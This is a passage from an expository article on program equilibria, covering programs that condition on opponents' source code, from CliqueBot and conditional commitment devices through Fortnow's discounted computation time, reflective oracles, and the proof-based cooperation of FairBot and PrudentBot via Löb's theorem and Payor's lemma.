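| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

Unlike text comparison, this approach does not depend on wording. "Cooperate if player 1 cooperates" and "cooperate unless player 1 fails to cooperate" have the same coherent outcomes against any opponent, so two programmers who both want conditional cooperation can write it differently and still cooperate. In a coherent outcome, a player with this condition never cooperates while the opponent defects.

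But in the second row, mutual defection is as coherent as mutual cooperation, so the programs don't determine what the players receive. Van der Hoek and colleagues reply that a game may also have no Nash equilibrium, or several. The comparison seems weak, because players can still choose among Nash equilibria, whereas here they have already submitted their programs and can no longer choose. They also prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself through a chain of conditions. Tit-for-tat in a repeated game meets this condition because it responds only to past moves, but one-shot cooperation needs two programs that each respond to the other's present move, which violates it.

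Finding a coherent outcome can also be hard. Checking a proposed outcome is quick, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a game in which each variable is a player who can choose either action. One more player has a condition that can hold only if those choices make the formula true.

### Private information

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, which is information only that player holds. A player's choice of device can reveal their type. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a prize lies in one of three places. Player 1 starts at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each learns only whether the prize is there. Each gets $1 if both go to the prize. Without communication, they can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. They can always succeed if each has a stubborn device and a flexible one. The stubborn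 device keeps its player in place. The flexible device sends its player to the other player's place if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. A player who finds the prize submits the stubborn device, and a player who doesn't submits the flexible one.

Revealing information can also undo an agreement. In a game from Peters and Szentes, Row has one of two equally likely types, and only Row knows which.

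| | Type 1, Column plays b₁ | Type 1, Column plays b₂ | Type 2, Column plays b₁ | Type 2, Column plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Row plays a₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A trusted mediator could ask Row for the type and then instruct the players to choose (a₁, b₁) for type 1 and (a₂, b₂) for type 2. Both would get 3. Row would not lie, since lying would give Row 2, and Column would accept, since playing without the mediator gives Column 2.5.

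Contracts cannot replace this mediator. Column's action has to depend on the type, so Row must offer a different contract for each type, and Column can learn the type by reading Row's contract. Column can offer a contract that leaves both actions open, and choose after reading Row's. If the type is 1, Row's harshest response is to play a₁ with probability 5/6. Column still gets 19/6, or about 3.17, which is more than 3, so Column deviates.

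Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, obtains a larger set of payoffs. Players commit after learning their types, and the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible (no player gains by posing as another type) and interim individually rational (each type expects at least the payoff the others could hold it to). The mediator's arrangement meets both incentive compatibility and individual rationality. As long as Column doesn't know the type, Row can hold Column to 1.5 by playing a₂ when the type is 1 and a₁ when it is 2. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, attribute the difference to Peters and Szentes's contracts, which disclose types unconditionally and so leave the player who has to punish exploitable.

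DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional. Their devices choose an action and also decide which other players may learn the owner's type. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold a type but not fake one. If all players submit the agreed device, they all learn one another's types and carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others share their types only with one another and punish the deviator. Payoffs then don't have to be incentive compatible, and equilibria reach every payoff that is feasible and interim individually rational.

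Their example is a territorial dispute in which country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection. If country 1 thinks the army is unlikely to be strong, it offers too little territory, and the two go to war. A conditional device lets country 2 admit the inspectors on the condition that country 1's device commits country 1 to an acceptable division of the territory and to not attacking the weak point.

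Like CliqueBot, these devices recognise only exact partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program version, which extends Oesterheld's simulation method and is an approximate equilibrium. They acknowledge that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough for either version. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and different implementations may be incompatible.

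The nearest existing devices are probably smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention them as a technology that could make such commitments easier. But letting others read an AI agent's code may reveal the very information that its device is supposed to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent place a copy of itself in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only the actions and disclosures that the devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes all its contents. Privacy-preserving smart contracts, which hide the code from everyone outside, might be one way to build such an environment.

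## Programs that may run forever and pay for computing time

Tennenholtz's language has no loops, and Kalai and colleagues require every pair of devices to produce an outcome. If players may instead submit any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory, their programs can search, calculate and run one another, but they may also never stop.

Economists first studied such players to find out whether a machine could be as rational as game theory assumes. Binmore, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), requires that a rational player also be able to exploit bad play. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. A Turing machine can predict an opponent by running it, provided the opponent stops. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in *Reflective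 Oracles* (2015), quote Binmore's conclusion that a Turing machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

### No program always gives the best reply

The game of Matching Pennies shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 had a program B that always stops and always gives the best reply, which here means the same action as the opponent's program. Player 2 could then submit this program, Q:

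1. Run the opponent's program on Q's own text.
2. If the result is heads, output tails. If it is tails, output heads.

Kleene's theorem allows Q to refer to its own text. When B plays Q, B stops and outputs heads or tails. If B outputs heads, Q gets this result in step 1 and outputs tails, so B's best reply would have been tails. If B outputs tails, Q outputs heads, and B again fails to give the best reply. This contradicts the assumption that B always gives the best reply, so no such program exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

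The argument assumes that B stops. If B runs forever, so does Q, and the result depends on the default actions in the rules. When both defaults are heads, the pennies match, and player 1 does have a program that always gives the best reply by running the opponent and copying its action. But player 2 has no such program, because player 1 can defeat any candidate by submitting this copying program. When the defaults are heads for player 1 and tails for player 2, player 2 has such a program and player 1 does not. The players cannot both have one, whatever the defaults are.

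Barasz and colleagues cite two later impossibility results, by Luca Anderlini and David Canning. Anderlini proved in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all its opponents are economic optimisers. He explains that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, restricts the games as well as the opponents. If the games belong to a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms, a program can act rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Canning shows that rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a copier gives the best reply to every constant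 program, and any constant program is a best reply to a copier, but two copiers run each other forever. A designer therefore needs some idea of the opponents in advance, as the author of a CliqueBot does.

Some of the difficulty remains even when no player has to predict another player who is also making predictions. Nachbar and Zame prove in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some computable strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have no computable best reply. Prasad (2009) shows in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* that no algorithm can find an exact Nash equilibrium of every finite game with computable payoffs, although algorithms can find approximate ones.

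The impossibility results do not rule out program equilibria, because they concern a single program that replies well to every opponent, and an equilibrium does not require such a program.

### A price for every step

Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows arbitrary Turing machines and deals with infinite regress by reducing a player's payoff the longer the player's program runs. Economists similarly treat a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. The model fixes a number δ slightly below 1 and multiplies a player's payoff by δ for every step that the player's program takes. Payoffs in the base game cannot be negative, so a delay never helps. If both programs stop and player 1's program takes t₁ steps, player 1 receives the base-game payoff multiplied by δ^t₁.

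| | Player 2's program outputs a₂ | Player 2's program never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's program outputs a₁** | δ^t₁ × u₁(a₁, a₂) | δ^t₁ × the highest payoff that a₁ can bring |
| **Player 1's program never stops** | 0 | 0 |

A program that stops without naming a valid action counts as one that never stops. Each player is penalized only for their own program's computing time, because Fortnow does not want to punish a player for an opponent's slow program.

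Suppose δ = 0.999 and both players submit CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If comparing the texts takes t steps, each player earns 2 × 0.999^t.

| Steps needed to check the opponent | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 |
| 500 | 1.21 |
| 693 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |

A player who switches to DefectBot skips the check, but CliqueBot then defects, so the player earns 0.999 if DefectBot takes one step. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore an equilibrium if the check takes at most 693 steps. With a longer check, each CliqueBot would earn less than 0.999. For the computers of 2008, Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A check of a million steps then lowers each player's payoff by about two millionths of a unit, and the limit rises to roughly 693 billion steps.

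### Which payoffs patient players can reach

Fortnow's folk theorem covers two-player games in which each player can get more than a certain floor in at least one outcome. If a pair of payoffs is feasible with correlation and gives each player at least the floor, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ below 1 for which some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within ε of the target. The equilibrium is exact, but its payoffs are only close to the target because the programs always use some time and because there are more probability distributions than programs.

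The programs are deterministic, but players may choose them at random. Each player inserts a random string of n bits into an otherwise agreed program text. Player 1's program then works as follows, and player 2's is the same with the roles reversed.

1. Check whether the opponent's program is the agreed one, whatever its random string.
2. If it is, combine the two strings bit by bit and use the result to look up an outcome in a shared table. Play player 1's part of that outcome.
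3. If it is not, run the opponent's program. When it outputs an action a₂, play whichever action gives player 2 the least against a₂.

As in the construction of Kalai and colleagues, neither player can change the odds by choosing their own string. If a player submits a different program and it stops, the opponent's program reads off its action and punishes the player. If it never stops, the player gets zero. A program that first tries to run the agreed program never stops, because the two run each other forever. With δ close enough to 1, checking lowers a player's payoff by less than deviating would.

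The punishment in step 3 is harsher than anything in Tennenholtz's language, because the punisher knows the other player's action before choosing. Player 1's floor is therefore

max over a₁ of min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂),

the most that player 1 can secure with an action that player 2 sees in advance. Fortnow calls the floor the "pure minimax", and the printed formulas mix up the two players' utilities, but this is the floor that the programs in the proof enforce. It is never higher than the ordinary minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1. In the Battle of the Sexes the minimax value is 2/3, but the floor is 0, since a punisher who knows the other player's action can always choose the other one. Patient players can therefore end up close to any feasible payoffs in that game, even ones where they nearly always fail to meet.

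Running a deviating program also carries a risk for the punisher. If the deviating program never stops, neither does the punisher's, and both players get zero. The equilibrium still holds because the deviator gains nothing, but the punisher's program is a poor choice against an opponent who may have made a mistake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer can avoid the problem by using CliqueBot, because D is the harshest punishment whatever the opponent does.

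The condition that each player can get more than the floor matters because even a tiny delay can break an agreement. Fortnow gives this example:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row can always get 1 by playing U and can never get more. Suppose the players want payoffs of (1, 3), which they could reach by playing (U, L) half the time and (D, R) the other half. Row gains by playing U at once, because checking only uses up computing time. Row's program therefore has to act without checking, so it cannot punish Column, who does better by playing L. Row's best reply to L is U, so the players cannot sustain the agreement.

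Lowering payoffs as programs take longer to run can also create an equilibrium where the base game has none. In Fortnow's Largest Integer game, each player names a whole number. The larger number wins 100, and equal numbers win 50 each. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a large enough number. In the program game, both players can submit a program that outputs 1 if the two programs' texts match and otherwise runs the opponent's program and adds 1 to its number. Each player then gets almost 50, and a player who switches to a different program either names the smaller number or runs forever.

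Fortnow's last example is chess, with a payoff of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Without discounting, equilibrium requires perfect play. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a program that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps earns less than one that resigns immediately, even if it wins. Searching the whole game tree would take too long, so perfect play is no longer worthwhile unless there is some unknown shortcut to it. Fortnow expects equilibrium play to look more like the play of real players, who search a few promising lines and estimate the rest, but he does not prove this and doubts that anyone could describe such an equilibrium exactly.

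### Oracles that answer some questions at random

Fallenstein and colleagues keep the ideal of perfect prediction and give the programs an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. An oracle for the halting problem would not be enough, because a program with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the same oracle.

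A reflective oracle O takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins and may consult O itself. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, O answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents the diagonal argument from producing a contradiction. Suppose M queries O on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If O returns 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, M's probability of outputting 1 would be below 1/2, so O would have to return 0 every time, which contradicts q > 1/2. A q below 1/2 fails in the same way. If q = 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the rule allows O to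 answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. They also extend the definition so that the oracle still gives consistent answers about programs that may never stop.

Players can now respond to one another without running one another. In Matching Pennies, let g and h be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. Player 1 asks the oracle whether h is greater than 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 asks the same about g and plays tails if the answer is yes. If h were above 1/2, player 1 would always play heads, so player 2 would always play tails, and h would be 0, a contradiction. The other cases where g or h differs from 1/2 fail similarly, which leaves g = h = 1/2, the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle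 in this way always play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, and that for each Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma these players defect, because they compare their actions while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed. A designer could instead write a program that cooperates if the oracle answers that the opponent cooperates with probability greater than 1/2. But two such programs may both cooperate, both defect, or both choose at random. All three outcomes satisfy the oracle's rules, so the result depends on which oracle the programs use.

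No program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, indicate how a diagonal argument proves this. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 to any question. Let T calculate this probability for the question "does T output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. T involves no randomness, so O must give the correct answer with probability 1. The probability that O answers 1 is therefore either 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 of it falls on the same side of 1/2. T then always does the opposite of what O predicts, which is impossible. M avoided this contradiction because it used only O's random answer, whereas T uses the probability of that answer.

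Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to its answers, although nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to players who have to learn how their opponents behave. Such players need a set of possible strategies that also contains the best replies to their beliefs about that set. Small sets can have this property. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one example contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat to this set destroys the property.

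With a reflective oracle, the set can contain every computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues construct limit-computable strategies for any computable game, even one whose rules the players do not know. As play continues, the probability that each player is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. But all the players must consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a fixed point that everyone knows. In a game with several equilibria, such as the Battle of the Sexes, sharing an oracle settles in advance much of what the players would otherwise have to agree on.

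*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a more limited reflective oracle that programs can compute. It answers questions only about programs that stop within a time limit, including programs that consult the same oracle.

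## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

A program could use a reflective oracle to find out what its opponent will do, but no program can compute such an oracle. A less ambitious approach is to look for a proof. A program may be able to prove that its opponent cooperates without running it, just as a mathematician can prove that a procedure always outputs an even number without running it on every input. The exact wording of the opponent's source code also matters less, because many differently written programs can provably behave the same way.

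Barasz and colleagues developed this idea at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They start with FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof, of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it. Vladimir Slepnev had already shown in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself.

### Statements about proofs

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the rule that if a statement is true of zero, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

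PA can also describe programs and proofs, because Gödel numbers encode texts as numbers. The textbook notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* start from a formula that is true when one number encodes a proof of the statement that another number encodes. A statement is provable if some number encodes a proof of it. Logicians write □x for the arithmetical statement that PA proves x, where x might be "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". The sign ⊢ is not part of arithmetic, and ⊢ x means that PA does prove x.

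The box obeys three rules:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x. When a proof exists, PA can verify it.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y). A proof of "if x, then y" and a proof of x combine into a proof of y.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □x → □□x. PA can prove that if x is provable, then it is also provable that x is provable.

PA cannot prove □x → x for every x, even though the formula means only that x is true if PA proves it. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to "PA is consistent", which Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove unless PA is inconsistent. Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955, extends this result to all statements by showing that PA proves □x → x only if it also proves x.

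### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other cooperates, which seems to lead to the same endless regress as two programs that simulate each other. Mutual defection also seems as consistent as mutual cooperation, because each program might defect because the other might. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) calls this a "circle of suspicion". Van der Hoek and colleagues found both outcomes coherent for players who cooperate if and only if the other cooperates. FairBot's condition differs slightly because it requires a proof that the other cooperates, and this requirement settles the outcome.

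Let c be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's definition, c is true exactly when PA proves c, and PA can verify this by examining the code:

⊢ c ↔ □c, and therefore ⊢ □c → c.

Löb's theorem then gives ⊢ c. A proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

James Payor gives a short proof of the theorem in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). Suppose ⊢ □x → x. The diagonal lemma provides a statement s equivalent to □(s → x), so s is true exactly when PA can prove "if s, then x".

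1. ⊢ s → (□s → □x), by the definition of s and distributivity.
2. ⊢ s → □s, by internal necessitation, because s is equivalent to a statement that begins with a box.
3. ⊢ s → □x, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ s → x, from line 3 and the assumption that ⊢ □x → x.
5. ⊢ □(s → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ s, since line 5 is exactly what s is equivalent to.
7. ⊢ x, from lines 4 and 6.

The proof relies only on the fact that a proof of cooperation would lead FairBot to cooperate, which follows from how FairBot works. It does not require the assumption that FairBot cooperates. Nothing similar is true of defection. FairBot defects whenever it has no proof of cooperation, so a proof of defection would play no part in its decision.

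The argument also works for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
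5. ⊢ (A and B), by Löb's theorem.

So the two programs still cooperate if their code differs in spacing, variable names or programming language, or if they use different systems of Gödel numbering. They may also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems contain a common core in which Löb's theorem holds, and that core can prove that both systems contain it. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that relies on PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that relies on PA plus "PA is consistent".

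FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does. No opponent can then earn 3 against FairBot, and two FairBots earn 2 each, so they form a program equilibrium. This guarantee depends on a property of PA that PA cannot prove. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, regards this as a flaw in the design. Few mathematicians expect PA to be inconsistent, but the possibility affects what the programs can prove about each other.

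### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that people who see this as a virtue are picturing CooperateBot as a trusting person, and offer a deliberately silly counterexample. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always "cooperates", yet nobody feels obliged to go out and spread it in return. They add that if someone cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

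They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if and only if X passes two tests:

- Cooperation test: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- DefectBot test: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". PA+2 adds to this the axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on upwards.

The DefectBot test is meant to show whether X's cooperation depends on what its opponent does. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns 3. DefectBot fails the cooperation test, so PrudentBot defects against it too, and each earns 1.

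FairBot shows why the DefectBot test needs the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But to prove that no such proof exists, one has to prove that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates along with everything else. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, whereas PA+1 can do so in a few lines. FairBot passes the DefectBot test, and PA can verify that it does, which leaves only the cooperation test:

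⊢ PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot ↔ □(FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot).

FairBot's definition gives the same statement with the names exchanged. Together, the two statements have the same circular form as those for two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation.

Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PrudentBot could cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that this cannot happen, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which is what PrudentBot's test requires of an opponent.

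If the DefectBot test used only PA, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and itself. If both tests used PA+1, it would cooperate with FairBot but still not with itself, because proving that such a program defects against DefectBot takes PA+2. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with its own copy only if the DefectBot test uses a stronger system than the cooperation test. A much stronger system lets more opponents pass that test without making PrudentBot exploitable, since the cooperation test alone prevents exploitation.

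### Computing outcomes level by level

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, after modal logic, the study of operators such as "necessarily" and, here, "provably". A modal agent bases its decision only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. A formula describes the decision, and every mention of an action in that formula stands inside a box, the operator for "provably". Agents that refer to no other agents, such as FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

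As an actual program, FairBot would never stop searching when no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not anyone can compute them. Even so, a computer can work out the result of any match between modal agents in finite time. The method uses Kripke semantics, named after Saul Kripke, which assigns truth values to statements in a set of "possible worlds". For provability, it is enough to arrange the worlds as levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one rule:

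□x is true at a level if and only if x is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has nothing below it, so every statement that begins with a box is true there, including □⊥. It represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at each further level one more system is consistent. In reality all of these systems are consistent, so the true outcome of a match is the one that holds at every level from some point on.

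Under this rule, FairBot plays C at a level exactly when its opponent plays C at every lower level. PrudentBot also requires its opponent to play D against DefectBot at every lower level except 0. Level 0 doesn't count because PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, and that axiom is false at level 0.

| Match | Action shown | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
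| FairBot and FairBot | both | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | both | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | FairBot's | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | both | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | both | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | PrudentBot's | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | PrudentBot's | C | C | D | D |

In the first row, both FairBots play C at level 0 because there are no lower levels to check. They therefore play C at level 1 and at every level above it. One commenter on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* suggests thinking of the levels as days. FairBot then behaves like a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the opponent defects, and then defects forever.

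In the last row, PrudentBot still plays C at level 1, because the DefectBot test ignores level 0, the only lower level. From level 2 on, the test covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot plays D.

The table also shows which systems can prove each result. PA proves that an agent plays a certain action if the action appears at every level, and PA+1 proves it if the action appears from level 1 upwards. FairBot plays D against DefectBot only from level 1 upwards, so PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, but PA cannot.

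Each level depends only on the levels below it, so every match between modal agents has exactly one solution, whereas the conditions of van der Hoek and colleagues may have several or none. Two of the coauthors also wrote a computer program that checked the paper's results. Critch and colleagues point out that the agents cannot physically exist, because they need unlimited time and memory. Barasz and colleagues say that versions with limited searches would behave the same way if the limits were chosen well, but Critch and colleagues are not sure that existing logic proves this for all of them.

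### How far the robustness goes

Modal agents respond only to provable behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot may treat such opponents differently, so it is not a modal agent. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, but modal agents do not need one, because they look for proofs about particular matches.

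Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent has to consider how its opponent treats some third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot therefore needs a reference like the one it makes to DefectBot, though that reference may look arbitrary, and transhumanist_atom_understander complains of its "weird form" in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (2026). For the proof, suppose that X is a rank-0 agent, which considers only what PA can prove about its opponent's action towards X, and that X provably cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X therefore cannot tell the two apart and cooperates with both.

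PrudentBot's DefectBot test makes it more sensitive to small differences in logical strength. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) describes a FairBot variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But against DefectBot it plays C at levels 0 and 1 and D only from level 2, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against the variant, which defects in return, and both earn 1. They would cooperate if PrudentBot's test used PA+2, but a slightly more elaborate variant would then cause the same problem. PrudentBot isn't simply an improvement on FairBot, because it earns one unit more against CooperateBot but one unit less against this variant.

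### No agent does best against everyone

For any program X, an opponent could defect against X and cooperate with every other program. X would then earn at most 1, while any other program could earn 3 by defecting, so no program can earn the highest possible payoff against every opponent. This opponent is rather artificial, so Barasz and colleagues ask whether PrudentBot or any other modal agent might be the best modal agent in some useful sense, and they find three obstacles.

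TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It rewards plainly foolish behaviour, and no agent that defects against DefectBot can get it to cooperate. More generally, whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's text and defecting against everything else. But JustBot treats every opponent exactly as FairBot does, so modal agents cannot respond to the two differently and therefore cannot exploit JustBot. A comparison limited to modal opponents thus cannot rank FairBot above JustBot, even though no program of any kind can exploit FairBot.

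The third obstacle is a family of slow cooperators called WaitFairBot. For a chosen number K, WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. The consistency condition is true, but PA+K cannot prove it. In terms of levels, WaitFairBot plays D up to level K, as DefectBot does. If K is large and the opponent defects against DefectBot, its move is already fixed at D by level K, and the two never cooperate. A modal agent can therefore defect against DefectBot or cooperate with every WaitFairBot, but not both.

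Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a good standard. They expect that naturally occurring agents would either ignore their opponents, like CooperateBot, or respond sensibly to predictions, like FairBot, and PrudentBot does well against both kinds. They know of no formal version of this argument, and the variant that PrudentBot defects against suggests that "sensible" would be hard to define. They are also cautious about applications, because the theorems assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even governments and companies resemble these agents only loosely. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot would still have to settle which one to aim for.

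### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it gives little idea of how a player might reason its way to cooperation. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* offers an easier argument, based on a suggestion by Payor. A player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will not betray it.

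A fair player never betrays anyone, and it cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent won't betray it. A proof that the opponent cooperates is enough, because betrayal requires defection. When two fair players meet, each can prove that the other won't betray it, so both cooperate.

The lemma behind this argument first appeared in Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). It states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof runs as follows:

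1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is true of any statement x.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will cooperate. By the lemma, a group cooperates if its members are known to cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy.

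Line 3 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma starts from a stronger assumption. In exchange, it requires less of the logic.

| | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | ⊢ □x → x | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x |
| **What makes the group cooperate** | a proof that everyone cooperates | a proof that a proof of cooperation would be enough |
| **Rules for the box** | necessitation, distributivity, internal necessitation | necessitation, distributivity |
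| **Extra self-referring statement in the proof** | yes | no |

Critch uses the lemma to prove cooperation among three agents, each of which may use a different extension of PA. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves the statement "if all three systems prove that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will cooperate." Critch estimates that the proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor also describes a group whose members all defer to a single trusted process, which acts only if it can prove that its action will make everyone cooperate. This simplifies the logic, but Payor warns that the group becomes easier to manipulate if nobody verifies the process properly.

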